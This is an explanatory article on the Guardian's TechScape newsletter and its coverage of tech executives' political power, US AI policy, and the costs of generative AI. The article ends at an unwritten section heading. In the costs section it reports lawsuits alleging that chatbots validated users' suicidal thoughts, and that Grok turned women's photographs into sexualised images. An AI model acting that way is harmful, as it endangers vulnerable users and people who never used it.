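# Blake Montgomery's TechScape newsletter on AI and the power of technology companies

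## What is TechScape, and what did Blake Montgomery do with it?

TechScape is the free weekly technology newsletter of the Guardian, a British daily newspaper with a large US newsroom. The Guardian emails it to subscribers and also posts each edition on its website as an article. Alex Hern, then the paper's UK technology editor, started it, and Blake Montgomery, the US tech editor, has written most of it since October 2024. In the two years since, a handful of AI companies have become some of the most valuable businesses in the world, and their chief executives have become political figures. Montgomery's editions cover what those executives want, who pays for the datacentres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models), and how far to believe the companies' warnings about their own products.

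Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers, published the launch notice. Hern was to write every Wednesday, and the first edition came out on 13 July, almost certainly in 2021. The notice gives no year, but it describes the edition's subject as a controversial new AI tool that offered a glimpse of the future of work and might be a cover for intellectual property theft. That fits GitHub Copilot, a program that writes computer code, which GitHub had released in preview two weeks before 13 July 2021. If so, the newsletter covered AI from its first week, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

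The pitch to readers relied largely on Hern's record as a reporter. For earlier stories, he had created his own cryptocurrency and worked from a virtual-reality office. He had also covered the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data was harvested for political campaigns. He called TechScape the Guardian's "flagship technology newsletter" and said he wanted to talk with readers about anything they and he found interesting, from AI to the wireless networks in their homes. As announced, TechScape was one enthusiast's letter to readers, with no larger stated purpose than keeping them up to date.

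Montgomery worked in faster-paced news before writing TechScape. EdSurge's *Blake Montgomery* mentions a degree in English from Stanford and a nonfiction graphic novel. Montgomery then reported for EdSurge, a news site about education technology, and later covered technology and breaking news for BuzzFeed and the Daily Beast. In September 2023, the Guardian hired Montgomery, then technology news editor at Gizmodo, as US tech editor, according to *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor* (Roush, 2023).

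Montgomery took over in the edition of 8 October 2024 and told readers to expect an explanation of the week's main technology news, visits to odd niches, the best of the Guardian's reporting, and practical tips. The launch notice had also promised weird tales, but not a selection of other people's journalism, which is the part of Montgomery's plan that has shaped the newsletter most. Elon Musk took up much of the space in the 2024 editions, and by July 2025 companies' spending on AI had become a subject of its own.

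It is harder to tell how well the other promises held up. *Blake Montgomery*, an index on the site journalist.net, lists 21 of Montgomery's Guardian pieces from April to August 2026, with a few lines of summary for each. Some are TechScape editions and others are news stories. Nearly all concern AI companies, datacentres, Meta or Donald Trump's dealings with the industry. Nothing in the summaries looks like a practical tip and not much looks like an odd niche, but those would be the first things left out of such short summaries.

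Montgomery was still hosting TechScape in August 2026, when an edition titled *Meta's legal jeopardy is growing by the day* opened with "I'm your host, Blake Montgomery". It is less clear who hosted in the autumn. The Guardian's *Technology* feed lists a TechScape edition of 20 October 2026, on the dangers of letting tech billionaires shape the world, without naming a host, and Johana Bhuiyan and Dara Kerr, who also cover technology for the Guardian, have each stood in for Montgomery. The Guardian does not appear to publish subscriber numbers for the newsletter, so any estimate of its reach would be a guess.

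### How an edition is put together

A typical edition opens with a greeting that lists the week's subjects, followed by one or two pieces of commentary, usually by the host. It then runs long extracts from colleagues' stories for the paper and ends with a list of links under the heading "The wider TechScape". By June 2026 Montgomery had added bullet-point summaries at the top of the commentary so that subscribers could get the argument without reading the piece.

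This format is awkward to quote because one headline may cover several writers' work. The edition of 27 January 2026 is an example. It appeared just after the World Economic Forum's annual January meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, Switzerland. The Guardian headlined it "At Davos, tech CEOs laid out their vision for AI's world domination", and an aggregator reposted it as *At Davos, Tech CEOs Share Their Vision for AI's Worldwide Impact* (2026). The repost lists a single author, but the edition had three. In his greeting, Montgomery calls it "a team effort" and explains who wrote what.

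Heather Stewart's Davos report describes a main street where technology firms and consultancies had taken over almost every shopfront, and a conference hall where delegates sat through many sessions on what AI could do for them. The report centres on Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who calls datacentres "token factories" (tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces). Nadella proposed building these factories across the world, in rich and poor countries, and connecting them to each country's electricity grid and telecoms network. He argued that this would bring the benefits of AI to everyone. Musk, a late addition to the programme, mostly wanted to talk about Mars. Stewart connects this focus to the stock market listing that his rocket company, SpaceX, seemed to be preparing.

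The second half of Stewart's item is about money. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told the Financial Times that parts of AI investment looked "bubble-like" but that "we" would be fine if the bubble burst. Stewart adds in brackets that he meant Google, not society at large. Nadella said it would be a bubble if the only companies anyone talked about were technology firms. Stewart writes, in the first person, that she did not find this reassuring. So even the reported item contains an opinion, and a reader who skipped the greeting would naturally attribute it to Montgomery.

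Montgomery's own contribution follows and is about two startups. The first, Thinking Machines Lab, belongs to Mira Murati, formerly the chief technology officer of OpenAI. That month Murati had fired her own chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. The Wall Street Journal and Zoph give different reasons for the firing. Within hours, Zoph and two others from the company had reportedly signed with OpenAI, which they had left the year before. Montgomery enjoys the gossip, then turns to the companies' finances. Murati's company had raised $2bn since February 2025, and investors valued it at $12bn. It had released one product, a tool called Tinker that helps customers adapt language models to their needs. The other startup, Humans&, was three months old. Its founders came from Google, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, and it had raised $480m at a valuation of $4.48bn. It had no product, which Montgomery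 repeats for comic effect.

The two companies' combined valuation of about $16.5bn rests on one product with a rather narrow market. Montgomery credits the facts to the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, and adds the pairing of the two companies, the comparison with Hollywood (AI researchers as superstars, AI tools as the productions they star in) and a scornful tone.

The scorn is partly fair, since the figures show how little investors asked for before they paid. But a company that trains or studies AI models often has nothing to sell for its first year or two, and some investors who accepted that have done extremely well. Anthropic raised $580m in 2022, about a year before it opened its Claude chatbot to the public. By June 2026, according to the summaries in *Blake Montgomery*, Montgomery was reporting that it was valued at $965bn. The lack of a product is therefore weaker evidence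 of folly than the jokes imply. Montgomery does acknowledge in the piece that the money is an "enormous but uncertain" bet on the future, but gives readers no way to judge the odds.

The third item, by Nick Robins-Early, is the most conventional reporting of the three. Musk had announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, were now running without human safety monitors. A Tesla vice-president then clarified that only a few were, mixed in with a fleet that still had monitors. Robins-Early uses the episode to compare the rules in Texas and California. The Texas department of motor vehicles had no regulatory authority over driverless cars, and operators could start without applying to anyone, although the state was due to introduce an authorisation system within months. A private owner could send out an empty car as long as it met traffic laws and safety standards. California puts commercial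 operators through three stages of testing and permits, and was considering further requirements. When Musk announced a ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area the previous October, regulators there said that Tesla had no authorisation to offer the public driverless rides, paid or unpaid. Robins-Early quotes the Texas transportation code and a statement from the department, so readers can check his claim about lax regulation against its source, which Montgomery's piece on startups does not really allow them to do with its claims.

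### Framing

None of the three writers makes an obvious factual error, yet the edition leaves a clear impression of an industry with too much money and too little supervision. Academics usually call the way this happens framing. Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, gave the standard account in a 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. He wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, in a way that promotes one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement, and a remedy. He also stressed that what a writer leaves out is as much a part of the frame as what the writer includes. Framing in this sense is different from bias, since anyone reporting on Davos has to choose what to describe.

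The scheme separates the writers quite well in January's edition. Robins-Early presents thinly supervised driverless cars as the problem and Texas law as the cause, and hints at a remedy by comparing Texas with California, but doesn't recommend one. Montgomery defines the problem as billions going to companies with little or nothing to sell, and judges it in nearly every sentence. The piece covers the cause in a few words about the star status of AI researchers. It offers no remedy, and it isn't clear who could apply one, since the money is private.

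The headline also frames the story. "World domination" appears there and in Montgomery's greeting, but Stewart's report contains nothing that strong. In the report, executives hope that AI's physical infrastructure will "blanket the world", and Nadella talks about spreading benefits. A repost changed the phrase in the title to "worldwide impact", which makes the same article sound like a conference summary. The phrase is a joke by Montgomery or a headline writer, so the edition is not evidence that the Guardian reported plans for domination.

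Montgomery writes both commentary and news reports, sometimes on the same story in the same week, so the byline alone does not separate the two. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, came to trial in April 2026, a news report under Montgomery's byline set out both sides' cases. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission he had helped to found it on, and OpenAI answered that he had supported the change years earlier. The report also covered jury selection, where most of the jurors said they could be impartial about Musk. The same month, in *The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial*, Montgomery wrote that the case was a matter of grudges and had taught the public almost nothing about how to govern AI. Montgomery did both again in May after the jury found for OpenAI, with one article on what the verdict meant for the company's planned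 stock market listing and another asking what anyone had learned.

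## How does it portray the power and politics of tech executives?

Montgomery took over TechScape four weeks before the US presidential election of November 2024, and much of the early editions covered Elon Musk's efforts to get Donald Trump elected. Musk had bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and joined him on stage at a rally in October. His Super Pac (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money but cannot give it directly to candidates) then began giving $1m a day to swing-state voters who had signed its petition. In total, Musk spent more than $250m on the election.

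The October and November editions covered this campaigning, Musk's political aims abroad, other chief executives' phone calls to Trump, and X's role in the campaign. They share the argument that great wealth and ownership of a mass medium were now combined in support of a single candidate. Most rich donors have to buy the public's attention from someone else, usually through advertising. Musk could pay for advertising and also set the rules of a network that tens of millions of people used, where his own account had more than 200 million followers.

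Musk's record abroad fits this argument less well. On the day of Montgomery's first edition, Brazil's supreme court lifted a ban on X that had lasted more than five weeks. Musk had refused to block accounts that the court accused of spreading disinformation. He had the money and the medium in Brazil too, but X returned only after it had paid its fines and met the court's demands.

The public knew of the telephone calls mainly from Trump. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *With the election still too close to call, Trump says tech CEOs*, reported that he told a rally he had spoken to the "leader of Google", and the next day told the podcast host Joe Rogan that he meant Sundar Pichai. Trump had good reason to advertise such calls in a tied race, and even if his account was accurate, a call is not an endorsement. Google was fighting the US government in two antitrust cases at the time, so Pichai would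 have wanted to be on speaking terms with whoever won. This is a more cautious kind of power than Musk's, and it probably looks much the same whichever party is ahead.

### X as a weapon

Montgomery (2024) made the argument most fully on election day in *X reaches its final form*, calling the network Musk's weapon. He began with the "election integrity community", a forum on X with more than 50,000 members, where Musk had asked his followers to report possible voter fraud. Experts told Johana Bhuiyan that it resembled Stop the Steal, a Facebook group for people who rejected the result of the 2020 election. Members of the X forum cited torn ballots, a test of an ABC News system and a postal worker delivering ballots as evidence of fraud. Some tried to identify the people in the pictures, who had done nothing wrong.

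Montgomery argued that Musk, who had paid $44bn for Twitter and had not made it a financial success, was using politics to get a return on the purchase. Dan Milmo, another Guardian journalist, had written that the benefit to Musk need not be only financial. Montgomery compared Musk's pro-Trump posts, and his decision to restore Trump's banned account, to "in-kind contributions" (donations of goods or services instead of cash) that would benefit Musk if Trump won.

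The forum is good evidence for part of this, since Musk promoted it openly and anyone could read what its members posted. The evidence is weaker that Musk was favouring some people's posts and hiding others'. That claim rests on a Washington Post finding that, among the 100 congressional accounts that posted most, only Republicans were going viral. But this could happen without any change to the ranking system if Democrats' readers had left or lost interest. A former Twitter manager gave roughly this explanation in OPB's *2 years in, Trump surrogate Elon Musk has remade X* (2024), attributing the pattern largely to an audience of Musk and Trump fans. The suspicion was reasonable, since Musk had previously told engineers to increase the reach of his own posts, but OPB judged that any theory about how he might be tinkering with the algorithm to help Trump was hard to prove.

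Montgomery ended the edition's item on X by predicting that the platform would lose value after the election, because traffic would fall and Musk's statements about voter fraud would matter less. The prediction did not hold up well. In December 2024 Musk posted more than 100 times in a day against a bill to fund the federal government, and Republican leaders dropped it. The following March his AI company, xAI, bought X for $45bn including debt, about what he had paid, though he controlled both companies, so the price is little evidence of what an outsider would have offered.

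The prediction that Musk would benefit was more accurate, at least for a while. Trump gave him the job of cutting federal spending in January 2025, but by June the two were insulting each other in public. They seem to have made up since. When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, Musk was one of sixteen executives due to travel with him, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

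### Money after the election

After the election, the newsletter had more executives to follow. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he stood in the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank to announce Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend $500bn on datacentres over four years. Musk, who had spent the most of the executives around Trump to elect him, said publicly that they did not have the money. These executives were not united, and Musk could not keep a rival out of the White House.

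A TechScape edition later that month covered Stargate together with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6m, excluding earlier research. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600bn in market value. The two stories are connected because much of the American executives' influence rested on the idea that only companies as rich as theirs could build the best AI. If DeepSeek could come close for much less money, governments had less reason to give those companies what they asked for.

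American companies increased their spending and Nvidia's shares recovered within months, but the worry about China lasted longer. According to the summaries in *Blake Montgomery*, Montgomery wrote in July 2026 about Moonshot and Alibaba, whose capable and often free models had led some people in the Trump administration to call for limits on access to Chinese AI.

An August 2025 edition covered surveillance companies that were profiting more directly from politics, through Trump's immigration enforcement, and presented their results as something of a triumph. Palantir, whose software helps immigration agents combine records from different databases, had just reported its first quarter with $1bn in revenue, although immigration work was only a small part of that. Geo Group, best known for running private prisons, also owns a company that supplies ankle monitors and a tracking app for migrants.

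Some executives celebrated too early. Shares in Geo Group and its main competitor, CoreCivic, soared in the weeks before Trump's inauguration, but The Marshall Project (2026), a non-profit criminal justice news organisation, found that both had since slumped. Deportations had surged, but the companies' gains from Trump's win depended on how much detention space the government bought, and it had used less than investors expected. Industry experts thought that could change during 2026.

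By 2026 tech money was also going into state politics. In the edition of 2 June, the day of California's primary elections, Dara Kerr reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had put in $66m. Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, had spent $26m, and Google and Meta had together spent another $10m. Brin's money made up nearly two-thirds of the $102m total. According to the newsletter, the donors backed candidates and ballot measures that suited the industry. The richest of them also had a personal interest, because campaigners were proposing a state tax on billionaires. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, opposed that tax too, and promoted a federal wealth tax instead.

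Kerr's figures support a different picture of executives' power from the one in the 2024 editions. They cover money spent, not any use of media networks to campaign, although Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. The donors also had narrower aims than Musk, focusing on particular taxes and rules in the state where their companies have their headquarters. Spending does not guarantee influence, either. Meg Whitman, a former chief executive of eBay, spent more than $140m of her own money on her 2010 campaign for governor of California and lost by 13 points.

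The same edition reported that Anthropic, valued at $965bn, had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup. OpenAI was expected to be worth more than $850bn when it listed its shares. Neither figure came from a public market, and one funding round could close the gap. Montgomery attributed Anthropic's rise to fast-growing revenue and successful products. He also described its public alliance with Pope Leo, who had just issued an encyclical on the social harms of AI. Anthropic was lobbying more as well. Its rise came while it was on bad terms with President Trump, whose administration it was suing over restrictions imposed by the Pentagon.

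### Would Trump rein in AI?

Anthropic's quarrel with the government matters for a forecast Montgomery made a week later. Attitudes toward AI in Washington changed that spring. Trump had revoked his predecessor's rules on safety testing on his first day back in office, and his officials spent the next year mocking people who worried about AI. Then Anthropic gave about 50 companies early access to Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that officials considered it a risk to national security. The New York Times reported that the White House was discussing a formal review of new models before release. In early May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to their models.

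In his 12 May edition, Montgomery saw a turn towards the Chinese approach in possible executive orders that would require frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to pass a White House review. The headline described Trump as "emulating Xi Jinping on AI". The comparison was loose. China makes companies register chatbots and similar services with the state before offering them to the public, and much of its concern is with political content. The American discussion was about a handful of models and what hackers might do with them.

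Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* explained the same events differently, saying that officials had changed their minds because Mythos showed them that the warnings were right. It noted that the National Security Agency was already using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. It also described a split within the government, with one group of officials phasing out Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, and another trying to get Mythos to more agencies. Its columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, welcomed the change but thought there was some reason to fear that Trump would use reviews to censor models or extract favours.

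Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called it off, saying he disliked parts of it. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures had reportedly telephoned him first. On 2 June he signed a shorter version, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. If they did call, this is a clearer case of executives' influence than the calls of October 2024, because this time a policy changed afterwards.

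In the 9 June edition, Montgomery called any prediction that Trump would rein in AI for safety reasons "laughable". As evidence, he wrote that Trump had replaced a reported mandatory 90-day review with a voluntary 30-day one and had signed an order on military AI that rejected heavy regulation. He added that the administration was talking about taking government stakes in AI companies.

The two reviews differ less than they seem to, because Trump weakened a plan that was already voluntary. Under the draft he declined to sign, which Gizmodo obtained, companies could have given the government access for up to 90 days, and a clause stated that nothing in the section created a mandatory licence or permit. The legal publication Lawfare read that clause as an attempt to pre-empt criticism that the plan amounted to licensing. The signed order kept the rejection of mandatory licensing but cut the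 window from 90 days to 30, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

The edition may also have counted one order twice. It credited the military order with a phrase about "overly burdensome regulation", but those words are in the opening section of the 2 June order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. That order also tells agencies to give priority to defending the Department of War's computer systems, according to the fact sheet issued with it, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The wording supports Montgomery's view of what Trump wanted, but if the two orders are the same, it is one piece of evidence, not two.

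Montgomery took the talk of government stakes in AI companies to mean that the government would gain when the companies grow. But owning shares may also give the government a say in what they do.

On 12 June, three days after the edition, the Commerce Department placed two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which restrict the supply of a product to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both. The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked access to an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, took it as a warning against relying on too few models. Critics said the controls, imposed ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out licensing, amounted to licensing under another name. The department had lifted them by early July.

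Montgomery was right about part of his forecast, that Trump would not slow the development of AI. The Commerce order kept people from using existing models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. It set no limit on computing power or on what a new model could do. Trump also remained enthusiastic about growth, and in July he attacked New York's one-year moratorium on very large new datacentres as bad for jobs.

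Montgomery's remark failed almost at once as a forecast about restraint of any kind. The May draft would have asked companies for access before release, and they could have refused, but in June the government got two finished products taken off the market. It is less clear whether it did so "for safety reasons". Preventing hackers from misusing a model is a safety reason by most definitions, and officials had worried about that since the spring. But they were also in a legal fight with the same company over military contracts, and the public evidence isn't enough to separate the two motives. "Laughable" was too strong a word for something that came so close to happening, even if it never took quite the form Montgomery had in mind.

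Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* offers a reading that fits June better than Montgomery's or Platformer's. The administration kept saying it opposed regulation while shaping the industry through export controls, voluntary tests and the terms on which it bought software, with few published standards. Congress had left it room to do so. Two House members had released a draft of a national AI law on 4 June, but Axios described Congress as frozen on the subject with the midterm elections approaching. This would explain why the executive orders and public remarks Montgomery relied on were a poor guide. They record what a government is willing to announce, and the action that mattered most that month went through neither. But a policy made case by case is compatible with almost any sequence of events, so Axios' reading would not have helped anyone predict the export controls either.

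TechScape's picture of who has power over whom changes between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 editions show a billionaire bending a network, and perhaps an election, to his will. In June 2026, the most valuable AI startup in the world had to withdraw its best products and negotiate for their return. Axios observed that without clear rules, companies may have to deal with personalities and politics as much as with policy, which favours executives whose calls the president takes. In August, Montgomery's edition on Meta's legal troubles described a further step in the same direction, a policy signed by Trump that would let private companies carry out limited cyber-operations against foreign criminals under government direction.

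## Which costs of generative AI does it report, and who bears them?

Most of the costs TechScape has reported come from the large amount of computing that generative AI needs to produce text, images and code on request. AI companies pay for the chips and buildings themselves, but the newsletter focuses more on the costs to employees, households that share a power grid with a datacentre, and people buying laptops. It also covers harm to chatbot users, the main problem it reports that has little to do with computing.

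### Jobs

The edition of 28 April 2026 covered job cuts, using reporting by Sanya Mansoor. Meta was cutting about 10% of its staff, and Microsoft was offering voluntary retirement to about 7% of its US workforce. Both were spending much more on AI infrastructure than a year earlier. The edition presented this as an industry-wide shift in which companies were cutting payroll to pay for computing.

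The claim that companies are cutting jobs to pay for computing differs from the familiar one that AI is replacing workers. A company cutting jobs for this reason may need its people as much as ever, but it has promised investors both a huge building programme and healthy profits, and wages are one of the few large costs it can cut quickly. People could then lose their jobs because of AI even if the models turned out to be useless, and some might be rehired if the spending fell.

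The timing supports the payroll explanation, but the figures only partly do. In January 2026 Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $115bn to $135bn that year, up from about $72bn in 2025. It employed just under 79,000 people, so a 10% cut is about 8,000 jobs. If each cost $500,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, which is probably a generous guess, Meta would save $4bn a year, less than a tenth of the minimum planned spending increase of $43bn. However, accountants spread the cost of servers over five or six years, so the extra $43bn would reduce profits by about $8bn a year, and the savings would cover half of that. The cuts therefore make some sense as a way to protect reported profits, but much less as a way to fund the spending.

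The evidence that AI was doing the work comes mostly from executives. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in January that one talented person could now finish projects that used to take a big team. He may well be right, since AI already writes much of the code at large technology companies, but he has an interest in showing that Meta's spending on AI is paying off. AI doesn't explain Microsoft's retirement offer well, because companies aim such offers at older and long-serving staff, whether or not a model can do their tasks. Meta's cuts also have a more ordinary explanation, because the company nearly doubled its workforce between 2019 and 2022 and has been shrinking it on and off since then.

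For these two companies, the edition's explanation seems somewhat better supported than automation, though both could be true. The cause is still unclear, but in July Montgomery reported that workers at Meta and Google were taking collective action over fears of losing their jobs to AI.

### Energy and climate

In *The trillion-dollar AI arms race is here* (July 2025), Bhuiyan and Kerr asked what harm the billions that Google, Amazon and Meta were putting into AI would do to the planet, the power grid and "creatives", the artists and writers whose work helps to train the models. Montgomery took up the environmental question a year later in an edition headlined "Big tech's lofty climate goals wrecked by energy-hungry AI".

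As summarised online, that edition reported that emissions rose 25% at Google and 16% at Amazon, with a similar jump expected at Microsoft. The Amazon figure is right. *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the company's emissions rose from 69.5m tonnes in 2024 to 80.8m in 2025. The Google figure is right only for supply chain emissions, which come largely from making hardware and building datacentres. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), by Google's chief sustainability officer, gives the 25% increase for those emissions. Emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2%. The total that Google counts towards its climate targets rose 18%, according to ESG Dive, a trade publication. *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) described that as the largest annual increase Google has reported.

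If Montgomery's 25% was for the whole company, the edition overstated the rise by seven percentage points. The headline is still justified, because Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, and in 2025 they were 81% above that level. To meet the target, it would have to cut them by nearly three-quarters in five years.

The reported 2% fall also looks less impressive given how Google counts emissions from electricity. Under the "market-based" method, a company gets credit for the clean power it buys under contract. The "location-based" method uses the average emissions of the grids it draws on. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* puts these emissions for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 2.8m tonnes by the first method and 15.1m by the second. The contracts do help pay for new wind and solar farms, so it is reasonable to give credit for them.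 But datacentres also run at night and in still weather. Google bought enough renewable energy to match all the electricity it used over the year, yet only about 65% of its supply was carbon-free, ESG Dive reported.

Amazon's figure is hard to attribute to AI alone. Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* lists delivery fuel and more packages among the causes, alongside datacentre construction and purchased electricity. Amazon's sustainability chief told McDonnell that datacentre building would keep raising emissions for years. The edition was at least right that Microsoft's emissions were rising. The Climate Code (2026), a newsletter that compared the three companies' reports, found that carbon emissions and water use were rising at all of them.

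Those emissions harm the whole world, but some other harms are local. Google consumed 10.9bn gallons of water in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It paid for projects that replenished 7.7bn gallons, but its target is an average across all its sites, so a town where a datacentre uses a lot of water may not have its own supply replenished. If a datacentre burns gas on site, neighbours may also breathe the exhaust. People in Memphis have complained of this at xAI's datacentre.

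Local costs like these prompted the moratorium that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered on 14 July 2026. Montgomery's article on it that month described a one-year pause on new "hyperscale" (very large) datacentres. Under the order, the state's environmental department must stop issuing discretionary permits for building or expanding them while it carries out reviews. The one-year limit comes from the governor's office, not the order, as Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) pointed out, so the pause could last longer. New York loses little from the pause for now because it has few of these datacentres, as Izaguirre noted in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (2026).

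Montgomery's headline was about Trump, who "rails against" the moratorium, and the article contrasted his arguments about jobs and competition with China with Hochul's about the environment and the grid. The day after Hochul signed the order, Trump demanded that New York reverse it, and she answered within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). But the parties are less divided on datacentres than this dispute suggests. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, wanted to ban new AI datacentres in rural neighbourhoods, and that Hochul and Trump both wanted companies to pay for the energy they use.

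Utilities normally recover the cost of new power lines and power stations from all their customers, so households pay part of the bill for what a utility builds to serve a datacentre unless regulators make the datacentre's operator pay for it. Brandt writes that Google's energy deals cover the full cost of the power it uses. Even if they do, a very large new buyer can push up the price of electricity for everyone else on the grid.

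### Prices

In the May 2026 edition, "AI costs are coming to consumers", Montgomery wrote that Google, Microsoft and Meta were sharply increasing their datacentre spending, which was making memory chips much more expensive, and that Apple and the big PC makers had warned of higher prices. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make the chips, were reporting record profits and expected the chip shortage to get worse.

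Three companies (the third is Micron) make nearly all the world's working memory. The chips that run AI models need a lot of it, in an especially fast form, and a new memory factory takes years to build. In the meantime, manufacturers move production to the customers who pay most, which leaves less for phones and computers. In Michigan Public's *Memory loss* (2025), an analyst at the research firm TrendForce said that demand exceeded supply by 10% and that device makers were paying 50% more for the most common type of memory than a quarter earlier. The analyst expected a further 40% rise in the next quarter. Together, the two increases would more than double the price in six months.

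The edition's forecast was correct but not especially early. Axios' *The PCs and phones you need to use AI are getting pricier* (2026) had reported in February that AI demand was driving up the prices of phones, PCs and games consoles. Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* adds televisions, streaming devices and cars to the list. Buyers pay these higher prices whether or not they use AI, and the burden probably falls hardest on people who buy cheap devices, because memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a $150 phone than of a $1,000 one.

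### Harm to users

In October 2024, TechScape discussed whether a chatbot's maker is liable for what the chatbot tells people. That month Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. She argued that the company shared responsibility for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots.

The law was unclear because US websites are largely immune from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's replies are written by the company's model. Character.AI argued instead that the replies were speech protected by the constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a verdict on who is liable.

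Similar lawsuits have followed. In a June 2026 news story, Montgomery reported that Kristie Carrier was suing OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT validated Alice's suicidal thoughts, and she wants the court to make OpenAI automatically end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI responded that the exchanges involved an older model and that it keeps improving its safeguards.

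Transcripts can show that a chatbot responded terribly, but it is much harder to show what would have happened without it. The number of lawsuits also doesn't show how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a rare failure would affect many of them, and a chatbot that usually responded well could also be helping many others, but both groups are hard to count. Some of the people harmed by generative AI never used it, such as the women whose photographs Grok, xAI's chatbot, turned into sexualised images.

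Much of TechScape's recent coverage of children is about social media rather than generative AI. The August 2026 editions on Meta covered a $375m penalty and a $567m order in New Mexico, and a California trial in which 29 state attorneys general were seeking up to $200bn. Those cases concern features such as infinite scroll that allegedly make social media addictive, so Meta's penalties are not a cost of generative AI. The cases may still influence the chatbot lawsuits, since both treat a product's design as the cause of harm.

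### Investors

TechScape has also covered the possibility that the people funding generative AI will lose their money. An August 2025 edition discussed whether the AI boom was slowing. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, struck many users as a modest improvement. *The GenAI Divide*, a much-quoted report from a project at MIT, found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

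The AI boom continued after August 2025, and anyone who sold AI shares that month because they doubted the boom or the models' progress would last probably regretted it. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold in the nine months after the start of September 2025, and Meta planned to spend at least 60% more in 2026 than it had in 2025. The models also kept improving, as officials in Washington found when they saw what Mythos could do.

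Montgomery was more careful in June 2026, under the headline "Rocky week for AI as shares slump but no sign of crash – yet". Falls in the shares of Alphabet, Samsung and SK Hynix had set off wider selling, but most of the long-term gains remained, and strong results from Micron pointed to a possible recovery. That reading has held up so far. Montgomery wrote about investors' doubts again in July, but these were mainly about Google, whose Gemini 3.5 model was late. The "yet" makes the forecast almost impossible to get wrong, but the hedge is reasonable because nobody can time the market.

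A crash would cause losses for people with pensions as well as venture capitalists. A handful of technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main US share index, so most people with a pension invested in American shares have a stake in AI. Stock market listings by SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic move more of the risk from private backers to the public.

### Space for benefits

TechScape gives the benefits of AI less space and tends to report them as news about companies. In May, an edition mostly about Musk and Altman described Gemini Spark, a Google assistant that takes over everyday tasks, as a sign of how much of daily life AI might manage. The clearest example is the July edition on Chinese AI companies, which had the headline "Headaches for Silicon Valley" even though the companies' free models are good news for a student or a small business.

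Some of the benefits companies advertise deserve little space in an account of generative AI. Brandt estimates that nine Google products, including smart thermostats, route suggestions in Google Maps and Waymo's driverless cars, helped others avoid 41m tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times the company's own. None of the nine is a chatbot or an image generator, so they do little to justify the datacentres Google is building to run chatbots and image generators.

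Costs are also easier than benefits for a weekly newsletter to report. A job cut or a lawsuit has a date and usually a figure attached, while an hour saved on paperwork has neither, and the companies' marketing already covers the hours saved. But readers need some idea of the benefits to judge whether a more expensive laptop or a higher electricity bill is worth it, and the newsletter seldom describes those benefits.

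## How does it judge AI companies' warnings about safety?

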